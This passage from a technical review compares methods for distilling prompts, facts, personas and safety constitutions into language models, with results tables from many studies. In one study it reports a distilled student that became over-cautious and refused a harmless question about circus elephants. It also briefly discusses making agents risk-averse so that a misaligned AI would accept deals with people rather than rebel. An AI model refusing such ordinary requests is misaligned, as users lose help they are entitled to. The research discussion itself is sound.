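| Loss | Answers sampled at temperature 0.25 | Answers sampled at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-text training | 80.7 | 78.3 |
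| Forward KL | not reported | 86.8 |
| Forward KL, flattened | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Reverse KL | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Reverse KL, flattened | 85.7 | 86.4 |

"Flattened" means the team divided both models' logits by 2 before computing the loss, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. In like-for-like comparisons, the forward KL beat training on sampled text by 7 to 10 points. Some of that gap may come from the sampling temperature, since neither column uses the unaltered temperature of 1. The reverse KL without flattening did about as well as training on sampled text, so access to the teacher's probabilities doesn't help much by itself. New facts consist largely of tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and the reverse KL has almost no gradient on those tokens.

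The forward KL also needed far less data. On the newspaper articles, it reached 93.0% with 20 training prompts per test question, while sampled-text training needed 200 to reach 93.3%. The choice of model to write the answers mattered less. When a much larger model from another family wrote them, the forward-KL student lost 1.3 points and the sampled-text student lost 3.8.

Kujanpää and colleagues also tested whether students could combine facts from two documents after training on questions about one document at a time. With 30 training prompts per document, Llama 3 8B scored 70.0% with the forward KL and 63.3% with sampled text, compared with 53.0% before training. They interpret this as deeper assimilation of knowledge. But the 6.7-point gap is no wider than the gap on direct questions, so it could be simply because the forward-KL student remembered more of the facts.

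### Inferences from a definition

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe et al., 2023) studied how well small models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, draw inferences from new information. Each context was a one-sentence definition of an entity too recent for the model to know. GPT-3.5 or the model itself wrote five different continuations of each definition. The student then learned to match a copy of itself that had the definition in its prompt, using the forward KL on the continuation tokens after the entity's name.

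In one test, the definition described *Dracula* as a horror series and the model had to choose an ending for "Dracula makes me". GPT-Neo, the smallest model, chose correctly 34.1% of the time without the definition and 60.0% with it in context. Distillation on GPT-3.5's continuations raised the score to 65.9%, and fine-tuning on the definition and the continuations raised it to 66.5%. However, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on unrelated names from 34.1% to 28.8%, while distillation reduced it only to 32.5%. The fine-tuned model had the definition in context while it learned the continuations, so the two methods differed in more than the loss.

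The second test used sentences from Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Distillation lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 31.0 to 25.3, about 63% of the improvement from having the definition in context. Fine-tuning on the same material lowered it only to 28.9.

In an ablation, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the continuations with text about other subjects, each preceded by the new name. Perplexity still fell to 26.7, about three quarters of the full gain. With the right continuations but the wrong definition, it rose to 33.6. So most of the useful information was in the teacher's probabilities, and the text mainly provided positions at which to compare them with the student's. Training on the mismatched continuations as sampled text, without the teacher's probabilities, could have taught the student only falsehoods about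 the new subject.

### On-policy context distillation

These experiments trained students on fixed text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, introduced OPCD, a method that trains the student on text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates answers to 128 training prompts, and the prompted teacher scores every position in them. The loss is the reverse KL averaged over these positions. Training lasts 50 steps, and the teacher stays frozen by default.

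OPCD's loss covers only the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, a study from the University of Illinois, points out that this kind of truncation biases the gradient. If $K$ is the set of kept tokens and $m$ their total probability under the student, the derivative for the logit of a kept token $a$ is

$$p_a\Big[\log\frac{p_a}{q_a} - \sum_{j\in K}p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} + (1-m)\Big]$$

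The last term vanishes only when $K$ is the whole vocabulary. Otherwise it pushes probability from the kept tokens to the omitted ones, regardless of the teacher. With 256 tokens, $m$ is usually close to 1 and the effect should be small. When the Illinois team kept only 20, training went well at first but deteriorated around step 700, and by step 1,000 the student wrote almost nothing but "maybe".

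OPCD's main tests used two system prompts that another group had optimised automatically. The medical prompt describes a knowledgeable assistant that analyses the options, picks the best answer and explains its reasoning. The safety prompt requires factual accuracy, attention to emotional tone, a balanced perspective and a final yes or no in a set format. The safety test measures whether the model recognises offensive or hateful text, not whether its own behaviour is safe. Each test had 500 questions, and the teacher and student were the same size. The off-policy baseline used teacher-written answers and the forward KL.

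| Model | Context | Without context | With context | Off-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

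OPCD scored higher in five of the six comparisons, and its average lead across all six was 2.3 points. The largest gap, 5.3 points on medicine, and the null result on safety came from the same small Llama model. A single score from 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so most of the individual gaps are weak evidence, although their direction is fairly consistent.

The team also distilled lessons that a model drew from experience. The model attempted 30 problems and wrote general lessons from its own attempts without seeing the correct answers, and the collected lessons were used as the context. On mathematics, Qwen3 8B scored 75.0% without the lessons and 77.6% with them in context. Its students scored 78.5% off-policy and 79.7% on-policy. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.4% without the lessons and 48.4% with them, and its students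 scored 51.6% off-policy and 53.9% on-policy. The puzzle test had only 128 games, so the difference between the two students is well within the noise.

### Why students outscore their teachers

In all of these comparisons, both kinds of student did better than the prompted teacher. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would have matched its score, so the tests must have measured something besides fidelity to the context.

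Part of the excess comes from how the team chose which results to report. It saved a checkpoint every two steps and selected checkpoints by their accuracy on the test itself. It reported the best checkpoint for the experience experiments and the average of the best three for the system prompts. The untrained models had no checkpoints to choose from. If 25 equally good checkpoints made independent errors, averaging the best three would add about three points. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Selection therefore can't account for a student that beat its teacher by nearly 14 points.

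The training prompts came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the student practised the task. Practice can make a model more consistent even though the loss never used the correct answers. The small Llama model initially scored 30.7% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer in the required format. A student that learned to follow the format more reliably than its teacher would gain many points without getting better at recognising hateful text.

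A useful control would be to run the same training without giving the teacher a context. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) included this control in experiments on translating logic puzzles into formulas for an automatic solver. Self-distillation without a context changed accuracy on three datasets by +0.1, −2.0 and +0.2 points. Training without a context therefore had little effect there, but this may not hold for the medical and safety tests, for which *On-Policy Context Distillation* reports no such control.

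### Separating the loss from the author

OPCD changed both the source of the text and the direction of the KL, so its advantage could come from either. Yu and colleagues varied the source of the text and kept the loss fixed as the forward KL over the full vocabulary. Their teachers had 4 or 8 billion parameters and their student had 1.7 billion, so this was partly ordinary distillation. When the teacher was given the correct formulas for each puzzle, student-written text gave higher accuracy in five of six comparisons, with an average gain of 1.7 points. The average gain without any context was 3.1 points, which suggests that student-written text helped with distillation generally rather than with the context in particular.

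Piskorz and colleagues found no such advantage when they used larger teachers that they had fine-tuned on the tasks. Across three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while the reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a prompted teacher. The teacher's context was a worked example chosen for each question, and the student wrote the training text (on-policy). On a test of choosing the right software tool, the on-policy student outperformed students trained on the same teacher's responses, whether they learned from sampled text or from full probabilities. But the on-policy teacher also improved during training, which a fixed set of responses doesn't allow, so the advantage may not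 come entirely from having the student write the text.

Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with the reverse KL but found that the forward KL worked best in practice. This finding and the results of Kujanpää and colleagues make it more likely that OPCD's gains came from student-written text than from the reverse KL. No experiment has yet tested every combination of loss and text source on OPCD's own system prompts.

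### Indirect questions and copied phrases

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5 7B about natural disasters that happened after its training. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about the disasters. One student learned the answers through sampled-text training. The other wrote its own text during training, while its teacher saw the article and the answer. On direct questions under strict marking, the first student scored 80% and the second 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, they scored 80% and 98%.

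This is better evidence of generalisation than a higher score on familiar questions. But it doesn't identify the cause, because the students differed in the loss, the author and the source of supervision. The teacher's context also affected the results. When it contained the article without the answer, the on-policy student's strict score on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%.

Some students also copied the teacher's phrase "Based on the text..." at the start of their answers, although they were given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens largely removed the phrase without lowering accuracy. Doing this could be harmful when the context is meant to make the student candid, because "I'm not certain" also tends to come at the start of an answer.

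### Forgetting

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer who distils a character into a model wants to avoid this, since the model could become more candid but worse at following instructions.

OPCD seemed to reduce forgetting. The team distilled the safety system prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student, then tested the student on medicine. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy student. After training on a navigation game, the on-policy student scored 67.1% on a test of instruction following and the off-policy student scored 65.1%, compared with 67.3% before training. On mathematics, the difference was only half a point.

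Shenfeld and colleagues measured much larger effects. Before training, their model averaged 65.5% on six general tests. Training on science questions lowered that average to 53.4% with sampled text and to 64.5% with on-policy self-distillation. Instruction following fell most, from 74.3% to 35.3% with sampled text and to 66.8% with self-distillation. In a separate experiment, they trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Sampled-text training shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation shortened them by 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

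Student-written text may not explain all of these results, because the loss and the learning rate can have similar effects. When Kujanpää and colleagues trained a student on fixed text, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with distribution matching and to 31.9% with sampled-text training. Mixing in ordinary instructions and penalising any departure from the original model's probabilities on them brought the score back up to 37.2%. In a 2026 follow-up, Padmanabhan and colleagues also used no text from the student, and their method balanced new knowledge and old abilities better than fine-tuning did on three models.

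Piskorz and colleagues varied the learning rate separately from the source of the training text. At the lower of two rates, average performance on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the teacher or the student had written the text. In a finer sweep on arithmetic puzzles, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting than student-written text at nearly every rate. Their teachers had no special context, so the result may not apply fully to context distillation. Still, it casts doubt on comparisons such as that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who chose each method's learning rate by its success on the new task and so may have trained the two methods at different rates.

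### Frozen and moving teachers

The developer must also decide whether the teacher changes as the student learns. In OPCD's experiments, the student did worse when the teacher always shared its current parameters than when the teacher was frozen. It scored 18.8% rather than 53.9% on Sokoban, and 50.0% rather than 56.8% on the medical test.

Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that such a teacher made training unstable, because random changes in the student fed back into its own targets. A frozen teacher was stable but gave worse results than a moving-average teacher, whose parameters move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's at each step.

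A moving teacher can pass on improvements that the student has made, which helps when the goal is to answer more questions correctly. When the goal is to reproduce the effect of a context, a frozen teacher keeps the target fixed. A moving teacher could in principle apply the context twice, once from its parameters and once from the text in its prompt, and so exaggerate a trait such as hedging, though neither team tested for this.

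### Shared instructions and individual answers

*The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* compared different kinds of context in on-policy self-distillation. With one system prompt for all questions, the student learned the prompted behaviour without losing accuracy. Distillation also worked for conversational styles, which the student learned faster than with two reinforcement learning methods given the same number of samples. It failed on mathematics when the teacher saw a different solution for each problem. The Illinois team attributes this failure to averaging across the changing contexts.

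*Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports the opposite for mathematics, where self-distillation from verified solutions outperformed off-policy distillation and used 4 to 8 times fewer tokens than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also succeeded with a different example for every question. Distillation can therefore work even when each question has its own context. The student may still learn something it can use on other questions if the worked solutions share a method, or if it will later need the specific facts they contain.

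Yu and colleagues tested the distinction with their logic puzzles. One teacher's context contained the correct formulas for each puzzle. Other teachers' contexts contained a single formatting rule that applied to every puzzle, such as "Use one fixed predicate name per concept". All the teachers were larger than the student, and distillation used text written by the student. The score was the chance that four sampled answers to the same puzzle would all be correct. The researchers trained on one dataset, tested on another, and compared the results with distillation that used no context. Over twelve comparisons with Qwen models, the correct formulas lowered the score by 7.8 points on average, while the rules raised it by 0.7.

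The average rule made almost no difference outside the training dataset, so the main advantage of rules over answers was that they did less harm. Yu and colleagues emphasise the best of their five rules, which did considerably better. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, one rule gained 14.5 points on a new dataset. Putting the rules in the untrained student's context had little effect, and lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. In training, the student learned from a larger model that could apply the rules better.

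The researchers' error counts also show that the score alone is not enough to tell whether a student learned its rule. With the smaller teacher, the rule about predicate names produced the biggest gain on one dataset, 13.0 points. But inconsistent names had affected only 2.8% of the student's answers there, and they became 1.4 percentage points more common after training. The gain came mostly from a reduction in other errors, such as formulas the solver could not read. A rule about the symbol for "all" worked more as intended on another dataset, where it cut the corresponding error by 21.9 points, compared with 12.4 for distillation without a context.

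### What accuracy reveals about a disposition

Accuracy tests are good at detecting failure. If a student cannot answer questions about a distilled document, it has not learned its content. Correct answers to indirect questions show that the student has done more than memorize sentences. Tests on unrelated tasks also reveal damage that a developer might otherwise miss.

Many dispositions, though, don't affect the score. A grader that checks only the year gives the same mark to "1874" and to "probably 1874, though I'm not certain". A student could lose all the caution that the system prompt induced and keep its accuracy, or even improve it on tests that penalise unclear answers. It could also match the teacher's score but do worse when the context is added back, as happened in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

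A closer match to the teacher does not necessarily produce a better score either. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students on difficult mathematics problems that they often failed, mostly using larger teachers and no special context. The KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, but accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The main test had only 30 problems, so the size of the decline is uncertain. One likely reason for the decline is that the teacher continued the student's mistakes, as in Thinking Machines' frying-pan example.

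The same tests would measure fidelity better if researchers compared the student with its prompted teacher on each question, since the two can have the same average score but give very different answers. A student that had absorbed the context would tend to share the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

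## Experiments with personas and principles

Researchers who distil a character or a set of principles have no correct answers to check the student against, so they have to train it on one kind of conversation and look for the trait in another. Their results conflict on whether the student should write the training text. Student-written responses were the only ones that worked in one experiment, but they taught the student nothing in another.

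### A constitution and fifty nonsense questions

In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) compared five ways of training a model on the same principles. They work for Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, and published the results on its website. Their context was a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They kept much of the wording but ranked safety first, helpfulness second and honesty third. The student was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a frozen copy of it with the shortened constitution in its prompt.

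All the training prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions about harmful subjects, in categories such as violence and invasion of privacy. The test questions had nothing to do with harm and came from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense. In one, the user says that developers accept 64% of an AI tool's code suggestions, a figure rising by 8 points a quarter, and asks how to organise code review once it reaches 100%. Kirkby and O'Neill used 50 of the questions unchanged and rewrote the other 50 so that they made sense. In a repaired version of the code question, the user asks when the rate is likely to level off. A student that had only learned to refuse would do well on the nonsense questions and badly on the repaired ones.

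| Method | Who wrote the training text | Training signal | Rejection of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | The student, during training | Teacher's log-probability minus student's, for each token | Improved |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The prompted teacher | The same | No improvement |
| Reinforcement learning | The student, during training | One grade per response, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No improvement |
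| On-policy iterative fine-tuning | The original model, which also criticised and revised its own answers | Sampled-text training | No improvement |
| Off-policy iterative fine-tuning | The original model, revising after criticism from Sonnet 4.6 | Sampled-text training | No improvement |

On-policy self-distillation brought the small model level with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, and close to GPT-5.4. On the repaired questions, every method except off-policy iterative fine-tuning left the student about equally helpful, and none of those students refused a sensible request, so the gain did not come from blanket refusal. Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that training requires both text generated by the student and a signal for every token.

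The comparison is weaker than that conclusion, mainly because of the off-policy self-distillation run. It took the objective designed for student-written text and applied it to teacher-written text. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the objective weights each sampled token by $\log q - \log p$. If the sampled tokens come from the student, the average update follows the reverse KL. If they come from the teacher, and the update has the plain form that Kirkby and O'Neill describe, the average push on the logit of token $a$ is

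$$q_a\log\frac{q_a}{p_a} - p_a\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

This objective reduces the squared gap between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the teacher's tokens. Under sampled-text training or the forward KL, the average push would be $q_a - p_a$. Sampled-text training also raises the probability of every token the teacher wrote, whereas this objective lowers it if the student already gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does.

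The objective isn't broken, since in the mountain example it correctly pushes "About" and "I" up and "The" down. But its failure on teacher-written text doesn't show how the forward KL would have done on the same responses. This gap is serious because the choice of loss made a large difference in the document experiments of Kujanpää and colleagues.

The two iterative methods don't fill this gap either. In one, the model revised its answers in response to criticism, so the student wasn't trained on what the prompted teacher would have said. The other, a reinforcement learning run, differed from self-distillation in the density of its signal and in its source, which was a different and much stronger model that did the grading.

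The experiment is also small. A rate near one half, measured on 50 yes-or-no judgements, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the comparison uses only one 4-billion-parameter model.

More awkwardly, Kirkby and O'Neill don't report the teacher's own score. If Qwen3-4B rejects much more nonsense with the constitution in its context, the student may well have absorbed that effect. If it doesn't, the improvement must have come from somewhere else. For instance, training on questions about violence might have made the student warier of any odd request. The repaired questions can't rule this out, because they aren't odd. A run with a different context, or with none, would have helped test this. Kirkby and O'Neill write that their experiment can't settle whether the student has acquired anything like a principle.

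There is also evidence that a student can learn principles from text it did not write. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters and steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activations) on synthetic text consistent with a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests and no jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The trained models still resisted jailbreaks better, especially in long conversations, where they outperformed prompted models. This result is evidence against a general rule that only on-policy training transfers principles. *A list of research directions in character training* tentatively predicts that on-policy distillation will generalise better because it deals with compounding errors, but leaves open where the balance lies. The two experiments discussed here seem to support that cautious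 view.

### A name the student never writes

Lazaridis and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they tried to teach a model a new name. Their context was one paragraph telling the assistant that it was EdgeRunner AI, designed by a particular research team to provide military intelligence and helpful answers. The student was Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and the teacher was the same model with the paragraph in its prompt. They applied the same token-by-token signal as Kirkby and O'Neill to text written by the student.

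After 100 steps, the student never called itself EdgeRunner AI. It never generated the name during training, so the teacher never scored it. Weighting the tokens by how much the context affected them left the rate at 0.000.

Their remedy was guided rollouts, a rollout being a response that the student writes during training. It works in three steps:

1. For half of the responses, the student has the identity paragraph in its prompt while it writes, so it uses the new name.
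2. Before computing the loss, the software removes the paragraph from the student's input and leaves it in the teacher's.
3. The update then raises the student's probability, without the paragraph, of tokens that it wrote only because it had the paragraph.

Every guided version learned the name. The best checkpoints gave it in 52% to 67% of answers to direct questions about identity, and much of the gain came within 20 to 30 steps. The test had 12 questions with five answers each, so the differences between the guided versions are mostly noise, though the gap between each of them and zero is not. Guiding one response in eight was enough, and guiding all of them brought no further gain and lowered the student's mathematics score.

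Lazaridis and colleagues call this method on-policy because the current student writes all the text. But at the start of training the student and the teacher are the same network, so a guided response is a response from the prompted teacher. Guided rollouts therefore apply nearly the same signal to nearly the same kind of text as the off-policy self-distillation that failed in the Baseten experiment.

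The two experiments probably had opposite results because the students differed in what they could do before training. Nemotron would almost never have produced the name on its own. Qwen3-4B presumably questioned a false premise occasionally, so its own responses included some of the behaviour for the teacher to reinforce. If that is right, neither experiment supports a general rule about whether the student or the teacher should generate the text. Before choosing, a developer would sample the untrained student to check whether the behaviour ever appears.

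### Where in the response the persona lies

Lazaridis and colleagues also asked which tokens carried the new identity. They ran the teacher over each response twice, with and without the context $c$, and computed what they call the evidence for each token:

$$e_t = \log q(y_t\mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the training prompt and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. In "My name is EdgeRunner", the evidence for the first three words would be small, and the evidence for the name would be very large. Their evidence mask trains the student only on tokens with positive evidence and drops the rest from the loss. To find out where the persona lay, they repeated the training on other sets of tokens:

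| Tokens used in training | Gives the new name | Gives its old name or a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| Negative evidence | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Evidence within 0.1 of zero | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The student learned nothing about its name from tokens that the context made less likely or hardly affected. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore place the persona in the positive "tail" of the evidence, the tokens that the context made more likely. The mask was still keeping about 66% of tokens at the end of training, which is more than "tail" suggests. The experiment shows which tokens were sufficient, but it does not narrow the signal down to a small part of the response.

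The mask was also unnecessary, since guided rollouts without it produced the highest rate, 67%. It hurt performance when the context was worked mathematics solutions. The student's best score on a competition test was then 39%, down from 53% before training, apparently because the tokens with the strongest evidence often gave away the answer to one particular problem. In the naming experiment, a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, rather than the mask, protected the student's mathematics accuracy, which fell by about 6 points without the penalty.

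Learning a name is closer to learning a fact than to acquiring a disposition. The paragraph also described the assistant's purpose, but the evaluation measured the name and mathematical ability, not whether the student behaved any more like a military assistant. Guided rollouts solve the problem of behaviour that would otherwise never appear, but it is not yet known whether they would teach a disposition as well as a name.

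### Loss and author in role play

The best evidence on how the loss and the choice of which model writes the training text separately affect persona training comes from role play. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to play characters from novels. The prompted teacher saw a profile of about 2,000 tokens covering the character's history, knowledge and way of speaking. The student saw a summary of about 100 tokens with little more than a name and a personality. The teacher was a slowly moving average of the student's weights, and the training data came mainly from a collection of almost 18,000 characters.

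The full method mixed the two KL divergences. Where the teacher was confident about the next token, it relied mainly on the reverse KL, and where the teacher was uncertain, mainly on the forward KL. Xu and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Both of these benchmarks use a scale from 1 to 5, with language models as judges:

| Version | CharacterBench average | CharacterEval persona consistency |
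|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| Text not written by the student | 3.29 | 3.22 |
| Forward KL only | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| Reverse KL only | 3.38 | 3.36 |

Changing the author did more harm than changing the loss, and the choice between the two divergences made no visible difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from a single training run, so the advantage of the mixture is uncertain. That advantage is also a little surprising, because the reverse KL gives its weakest signal on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and a catchphrase may be such a token even when the teacher assigns it high probability. The summary may have kept those probabilities from being too low, since a model trained on a famous novel can infer much about a character from the name alone.

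The benefit of student-written text was clearer in longer conversations. As conversations grew from 10 turns to 60, the consistency score of a student trained on its own text fell from 88.2 to 83.0. A student trained on text from a separate 72-billion-parameter teacher lost 16.5 points over the same range, and one trained on sampled text lost 22. The theory of compounding errors predicts this pattern and suggests that single-turn tests, which most of these studies use, will understate the difference.

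It is less clear what the student learned. On characters absent from training, it scored 3.44 when the genre was familiar and 3.32 when it wasn't, well above the 2.93 and 2.84 from training on sampled text. It cannot have absorbed these characters' profiles during training, so a good part of the improvement must be a general skill at building a character from a short description. A developer who wants one particular character to persist without any description would need a different test.

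### Caution and over-caution

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, distilled a disposition with a measurable strength. They wanted agents that prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on a fortune, in the hope that such an agent, if it turned out to be misaligned, would accept a deal with people sooner than risk a rebellion. Their target was a utility function in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last:

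$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

The certainty equivalent of a gamble $X$, meaning the sure sum that is just as good, is then

$$CE(X) = -100\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-0.01X}\big]$$

An even chance of \$100 or nothing is worth about \$38 to the agent, so it should prefer a sure \$40. A 75% chance of \$600 is worth about \$138, so it should take that gamble over a sure \$5. An agent that always took the sure money would get the second choice wrong, so the test can distinguish the intended disposition from simple avoidance of risk.

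The context was one of twelve versions of a constitution, each with 8 to 13 statements. The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with the constitution in its prompt, and the loss was the reverse KL on the student's own text. The 960 training prompts were open-ended decisions about subjects such as personal finance and research budgets. None used the format of the main test, which offered two options with stated probabilities.

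The constitution worked about equally well as a prompt in all four models, two from the Gemma family and two from the Qwen family, but distillation worked better in the Gemma models. The Gemma students, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, came close to their teachers, while the Qwen students, with 9 and 27 billion, improved much less and then levelled off. The loss and the author were the same throughout, and model size didn't explain the pattern, so the difference came from something about the model family.

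The amount of training also mattered. The Gemma students hardly changed over roughly the first two million tokens, then improved sharply. Anyone who stopped early would have reported that the method fails on Gemma and works modestly on Qwen. This is a reason for caution about the null results in other studies, which mostly come from one model and a fixed number of steps.

The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the decision. They hid the choice inside a larger piece of work, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the options and had the model divide a budget freely. Averaged over these four forms, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, more often than their own prompted teachers. Models trained directly on answers in the original test format were correct only 46%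 to 57% of the time. On the budget questions, those models often followed their training template and put everything on the gamble.

This is about the clearest case in this literature of a student keeping a trait that models trained on demonstrations lost. But each figure comes from the best of twelve students, with about 70 questions per test, and on the Gemma models the demonstration-trained versions did as well or better. Training on demonstrations also used different prompts and a different loss from distillation, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to who wrote the training text.

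The larger Gemma student learned to prefer safety, but not how strongly to prefer it. On gambles close to the point of indifference, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate reward, although nobody had asked for it. Statements of identity in the constitution, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

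The main outcome in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was an over-cautious student. The pilot experiment resembled the successful Baseten method. It used a teacher prompted with a safety constitution, student-written text and the reverse KL, but the model was Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images as well as text. Safety rose from 69% to 99% on one test, but on two others, judges found the student's answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% and 22% of the time.

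When asked about training elephants for a circus, the original model described the methods and explained why animal welfare groups condemn them, while the student began by saying that it couldn't help. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, whose answers became shorter and more like refusals when the constitution was in its context. They say the reverse KL then strengthened the tendency.

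Wen and colleagues tried adding a forward KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain. This brought helpfulness back to 46%, close to the 50% that represents parity with the original model, but the safety rating on the same test fell back to 51%, so the student was hardly safer than before training. Changing the loss only moved the student along a trade-off set by the teacher. Changing the teacher improved both ratings. They first fine-tuned it, with the constitution in its prompt, on a mixture of the original model's own answers and safer ones. Its student then scored 78% on safety and 81% on helpfulness. That teacher was both prompted and fine-tuned, so the gain came from more than the text of the constitution.

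This matters for the Baseten result because the repaired questions there had nothing to do with safety. A student that had become needlessly curt about circus elephants would have passed that control.

### Instructions to drop the character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a character persists when a user asks the model to be itself, since one that disappears is only a role. The experiments covered eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, and used three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompted teacher was GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model from a different developer, with a constitution of about ten first-person statements in its context.

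Their first stage used direct preference optimisation, a loss that compares two responses to the same training prompt:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The preferred response $y^+$ came from the prompted teacher, and the rejected response $y^-$ came from the student before training. The student's current and original probabilities are $p$ and $p_0$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's response, and less likely to give its own original response, than it was before training. Maiya and colleagues added a small amount of sampled-text training on the teacher's response and a KL penalty for stability.

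This approach uses sampled text rather than the teacher's probabilities. Unlike ordinary training on sampled text, it also includes a contrasting example of what the student would have said without the context.

In the second stage, the distilled model generated 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them. Training a model on its own samples usually teaches it nothing, but these samples came from prompts that elicited the character. In effect, this stage turned the model's manner of speaking into explicit statements about itself.

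Maiya and colleagues tested the result on 500 new questions with added instructions, such as one asking the model to ignore role play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then guessed which of the eleven characters the model was playing in each answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant's voice. Steering vectors preserved the character better than system prompts on two of the three models, and the trained students did best on average.

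In another test, the original model answered the first question in its ordinary voice, and the student then had to continue when the user said, "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, shows how often the character returned:

| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

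The students resisted contrary instructions better than the same models did with a prompt. As with the implanted false facts, one likely reason is that the training text rarely showed the character giving in to pressure.

Another test repeatedly offered each model two of about 150 traits and had it adopt one without saying which. Training on the loving constitution raised the correlation between the three models' preference rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also came to avoid traits opposed to those in their constitutions, even though the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. This is some evidence of a general change, although GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge.

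Maiya and colleagues didn't try a different loss or have the student write the preferred responses, so their success can be attributed only to the procedure as a whole. It does show that a persona can take hold without training on student-written text with a score for every token.

The May 2026 post *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the same trained models as agents that could use tools, for example to send an email, and found that their characters were weaker than in chat. Removing the agent set-up and asking the model only to draft the email closed most of the gap. The rest seemed to come from the email format. The training conversations had been chat, and the trait was partly tied to that setting. The choice of training prompts has a large influence on how closely a trait is tied to one setting.

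### Style without the habit

Maiya and colleagues' classifier recognises a character by how it writes. Style is nearly the whole trait for a poetic assistant, but judging a habit such as checking one's work by style could be badly misleading. Sadasivan (2026) encountered this problem in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* while trying to make very small models verify their answers, admit uncertainty and accept correction. Several large models with different roles produced 1,085 training examples. One wrote with warmth, another with rigour, and another criticised the result. The small models learned from this text through sampled-text training, in some cases followed by direct preference optimisation.

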